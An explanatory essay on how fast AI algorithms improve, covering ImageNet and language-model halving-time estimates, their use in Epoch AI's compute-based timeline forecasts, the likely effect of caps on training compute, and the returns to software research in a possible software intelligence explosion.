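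The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This figure relies on a very long extrapolation, because the largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a sequence of ever larger Transformers with two baselines. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led *Algorithmic progress in language models*, mostly accepts this criticism of the method.

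None of this tests image classifiers, for which the evidence is mixed. Hernandez and Brown found that GoogLeNet did better than AlexNet at every amount of compute, and that ResNet-50 did better than VGG-11, a design from 2014, at every amount too. But VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, though its final accuracy was higher, so it seems to be an improvement only at larger scale.

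The formula treats compute and algorithms as substitutes for each other. One of Epoch's two researchers acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that nothing in the data supports this choice over the alternatives. Few people train networks with an unusual amount of compute for their time, so the dataset can't show what would happen if they did. The nine-month figure is safest to use for networks trained at about the normal scale for their year.

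### ImageNet as a measure of progress

Even a perfect estimate for ImageNet might not hold for other images. Researchers spent a decade choosing methods by their scores on the same test, which could reward tricks that work nowhere else. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this with a new test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14%, but improvements on the old test came with even larger improvements on the new one. The progress was therefore real, although the scores were too high. *ImageNot* (2024) uses a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet and finds that different designs rank in much the same order.

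A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable halving time. Two networks can keep their order on a new set of images even if the worse one now needs only twice the compute to match the better one, instead of ten times. Nobody seems to have repeated Epoch's estimate on a second image test, and the results needed to do so mostly don't exist for the older networks.

Some abilities have also improved much less than the ImageNet scores. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* found that every network's accuracy was 5 to 8% lower on a new set of similar photographs, even when more than one label per image could count as correct. The accuracy of the five people who took the same test changed by no more than 1%. Networks had made little or no progress on this weakness in a decade, and training on 1,000 times as much data did not remove it.

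*Scaling Vision Transformers* gives mixed evidence on whether higher ImageNet scores carry over to other tests. Its largest network scored 90.5% on ImageNet, 3 points more than an earlier network called BiT-L, and beat BiT-L by 12 points on ObjectNet, a harder test with everyday objects in unusual positions. But another network, CLIP, scored only 85.4% on ImageNet and still beat the largest network by about 2 points on ObjectNet. Zhai and colleagues think this is probably because CLIP's developers had not fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

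In the discussion of the post, one of Epoch's researchers called ImageNet-1k "just a bad benchmark" for computer vision. Epoch had used it because better benchmarks were too recent to have results for older models. He also expected that some of the measured progress was "overlearning", meaning that researchers had adapted their methods to ImageNet in ways that don't help with other images. He gave the example of networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images. These networks score lower on ImageNet but adapt better to other image collections.

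Rates also differ between tasks. Hernandez and Brown calculated that the compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years, a halving about every six months.

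## How to use the estimate in a forecast based on compute

A forecast based on compute predicts when developers will have enough of it to train a system with some chosen ability. The forecaster projects how much developers will spend on their largest training run and how many operations a dollar will buy. Multiplying the two gives physical compute, and multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute passes the amount assumed necessary to train the system with the base year's algorithms.

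A forecast can depend heavily on the nine-month figure. Suppose the requirement is 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, a gap of three OOM, and that spending and hardware don't change. Halving every nine months is a gain of 0.4 OOM a year, so better algorithms alone would close the gap in about 7.5 years. At the ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval, they would take 3 years or 21 years.

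The interval matters much less if compute grows too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about 0.65 OOM a year. If we add that growth to algorithmic progress, the gap closes in just under 3 years at the central rate, 1.8 years at the fast end of the interval and 3.8 years at the slow end. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters most in forecasts where compute growth slows.

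### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI used the ImageNet estimate this way in a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast's compute requirement came from the Direct Approach, which uses a scaling law for language models to estimate how much compute a model needs before a human judge would have to read a very long sample to tell its writing from an expert's. Epoch's staff chose the sample length in an internal poll, using the typical scientific paper as a guide. Their 80% interval ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

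The forecast of physical compute started from a cost of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023. At about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Projected spending then grew each year toward a limit set as a share of world output.

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also came from an internal poll at first, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM. In July 2023 Epoch replaced the poll with the ImageNet estimate. After a revision that October, the rate was 0.4 OOM a year with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, or halving times of 14.8 to 4.7 months. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is just outside that range.

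Epoch then multiplied this rate by a "domain transfer" factor, because progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in computer vision. The factor has a median of about 0.66 and an 80% interval of roughly 0.36 to 1.24, which implies a one-in-five chance that progress is faster than on ImageNet. Epoch also capped the total gain from algorithms, with a median cap of 5.2 orders of magnitude. At the median adjusted rate, algorithms would take about 20 years to reach that cap.

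The simulation drew a value for every uncertain quantity, found the year when effective compute passed the requirement, and repeated this many times. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch presented these dates as the result of extrapolating trends, not as its staff's overall view.

The forecast's appendix doesn't match its main text. It still lists the yearly rate as a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 OOM and a standard deviation of 0.156, which gives an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75, the same as the discarded poll's. Its growth rate for spending also matches a superseded interval. Epoch most likely updated the simulation and forgot the appendix, and its published code should show whether that is what happened.

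The discrepancy is large enough to matter to anyone who copies the numbers. With a rate of 0.4 and the median transfer factor, algorithms contribute 0.27 OOM a year, a halving every 13.6 months. With a rate of 0.55 they contribute 0.37 OOM a year, a halving every 9.9 months, which almost cancels the reduction for applying the estimate outside ImageNet. Over ten years, efficiency improves about 450-fold at the lower rate and 4,500-fold at the higher one.

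### Progress outside ImageNet

When readers of the 2022 post asked what it implied for general AI, one of Epoch's two researchers argued for discounting the estimate. He cited the "overlearning" of ImageNet and the direct feedback it gives researchers, who can try an idea on it and see at once whether the score improves. They can't test ideas directly on a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

Ajeya Cotra made the same argument in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which based its compute requirement on the human brain. She therefore halved the rate of progress that Hernandez and Brown had measured. Epoch's researcher agreed that the rate needed some adjustment but thought halving it was unprincipled. He advised against using a point estimate of about one doubling of efficiency a year to forecast timelines.

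The Direct Approach model follows this advice by using a range of rates and a discount, but the size of the discount again comes from a poll. So far, forecasts of this kind have mostly erred by assuming too little progress. Cotra's median date was about 2050, and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, cites an argument that this was more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast for general AI was 2040, but updating it for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

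### Estimates from language models

Forecasts about language models no longer need to start from the ImageNet estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a formula like Epoch's to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The researchers also tried around 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

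Larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement in text prediction, and better algorithms for only 5 to 40%, a different split from the one for ImageNet. The estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, but the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 tests into a single capability number for each of 179 models. It estimates the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shares its algorithms and data. This reduces the problem of budgets and algorithms improving together. Capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute), while better algorithms added 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability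 therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. However, each generation supplied only four models, and the yearly reductions estimated from each generation separately were 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold.

In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year. Unlike the earlier figures, this includes gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions or reason at length. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. One example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so this kind of saving doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the most capable models.

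| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Published range | Halving time | Time for algorithms alone to supply three OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 (95%) | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 8.4 months | 7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, test scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |
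| Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.6 months | 3 years |

The close match between the estimates, nine months for images and 8.4 months for text, is only weak evidence that either is correct. The two studies use the same method, and Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both, so an assumption that distorts one result, such as that every laboratory has equally good algorithms, probably distorts the other. The match mainly shows that the method gives similar results on a second set of data.

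*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that similar halving times can also measure quite different things. It discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 for about a 600th of the training cost. Over seven years, that is a halving of cost every nine months. It roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to code that uses the hardware better, 8 to better data, and 5 to better learning algorithms, which alone would halve the cost only every three years. A forecaster who used the nine-month figure for nanochat and also projected hardware prices would count the cheaper hardware twice.

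Recent forecasts mostly don't use the ImageNet rate. Eli Lifland's notes for an update of the AI 2027 forecast, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), put software progress at 6.3-fold a year, using only evidence on language models. That evidence suggested about fourfold, which he raised to allow for improvements that help more at larger scale. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* sets its requirement by extrapolating the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Tadepalli's pooled rate still includes the ImageNet figure.

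### Whether a cap on compute would slow algorithms

Some newer forecasts also don't assume that algorithms improve at a fixed rate whatever else happens. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, algorithmic efficiency depends on research spending. This difference hardly affects forecasts in which past trends continue, but it greatly affects predictions of what would happen if governments limited the size of training runs.

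One reader of Epoch's post took the roughly equal shares as evidence that such a limit would achieve little. If about half of progress comes from algorithms, then freezing the largest runs at their present size removes the other half, and reaching a given capability takes at most about twice as long. (The same reasoning with the language-model shares gives a delay of 2.5 to 20 times.)

Another reader replied that the shares describe the past and can't predict the effect of a cap, because researchers find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow too. The first reader answered that most of these experiments are small and would remain legal under a cap on large runs. One of Epoch's researchers expected large experiments to play some part, since some techniques need testing at scale, but added that even an experiment much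 smaller than the largest run now uses a lot of compute.

Both sides can find support in how laboratories use their compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a public product. Experiments therefore use a lot of compute, as the second reader's argument requires, but a cap on the largest runs might leave most of them unaffected.

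Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express the dependence on experiments as a formula:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find as A rises. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If E stops growing, A still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year.

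Suppose β and λ are both 1 and efficiency has been growing by 0.4 OOM a year. Over 7.5 years, efficiency rises 1,000-fold if experimental compute keeps growing as before, but only about 8-fold if it is frozen. The second case is extreme, because the formula leaves out researchers' labour and freezing all experimental compute is much stricter than capping the largest runs.

A cap could also reduce the benefit of existing algorithms, if they work best at large scale. Using projections from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when measured at the growing scale of the leading models, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. These gains correspond to halving times of about 7 and 13 months. Nearly all of the gain at constant scale comes from the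 switch to Transformers.

This matters for a proposed treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also ban some research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the limit in five years could match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms. If the compute needed halved every 13 months instead, it could match a run of only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters had estimated and that the case for banning research is weaker. It also expects the opposite policy, restricting algorithms while compute grows, to work badly, because at today's scale even a poorly built Transformer would beat the older networks so clearly that somebody would notice.

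The past may also be a poor guide here. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, which gave them good reason to look for such algorithms. Under a lasting cap on compute, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

### AI that improves its own software

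The same uncertainty affects predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, become better at research, and make the next improvements faster, without more hardware. Most models of this depend on the returns to software research, r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

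Ho thinks such estimates contain two errors with opposite effects. Several assume that software improves threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold for the same research effort, r is about 2.1 times as large (the ratio of ln 10 to ln 3), which makes an explosion more likely. But the estimates also attribute to research some gains that came from using a few scale-dependent algorithms in ever larger training runs. AI systems with a fixed amount of compute would not get those gains.

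Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into it, though he doesn't rule it out. He gives roughly a 15% chance to software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year. Better data might make up for the shortage of compute, if AI systems could build better training tasks for their successors.

A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r, the ratio of their growth rates, is 1. Progress then sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent gain was about 9% per point, which is too little for progress to sustain itself.

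They don't replace the threefold rate with Ho's tenfold one, but doing so lowers the threshold to about 7% and reverses the answer. But the 9% is very likely too high, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports that AI had made them four times as productive. Research effort has probably also more than tripled each year recently, which would raise the threshold again.
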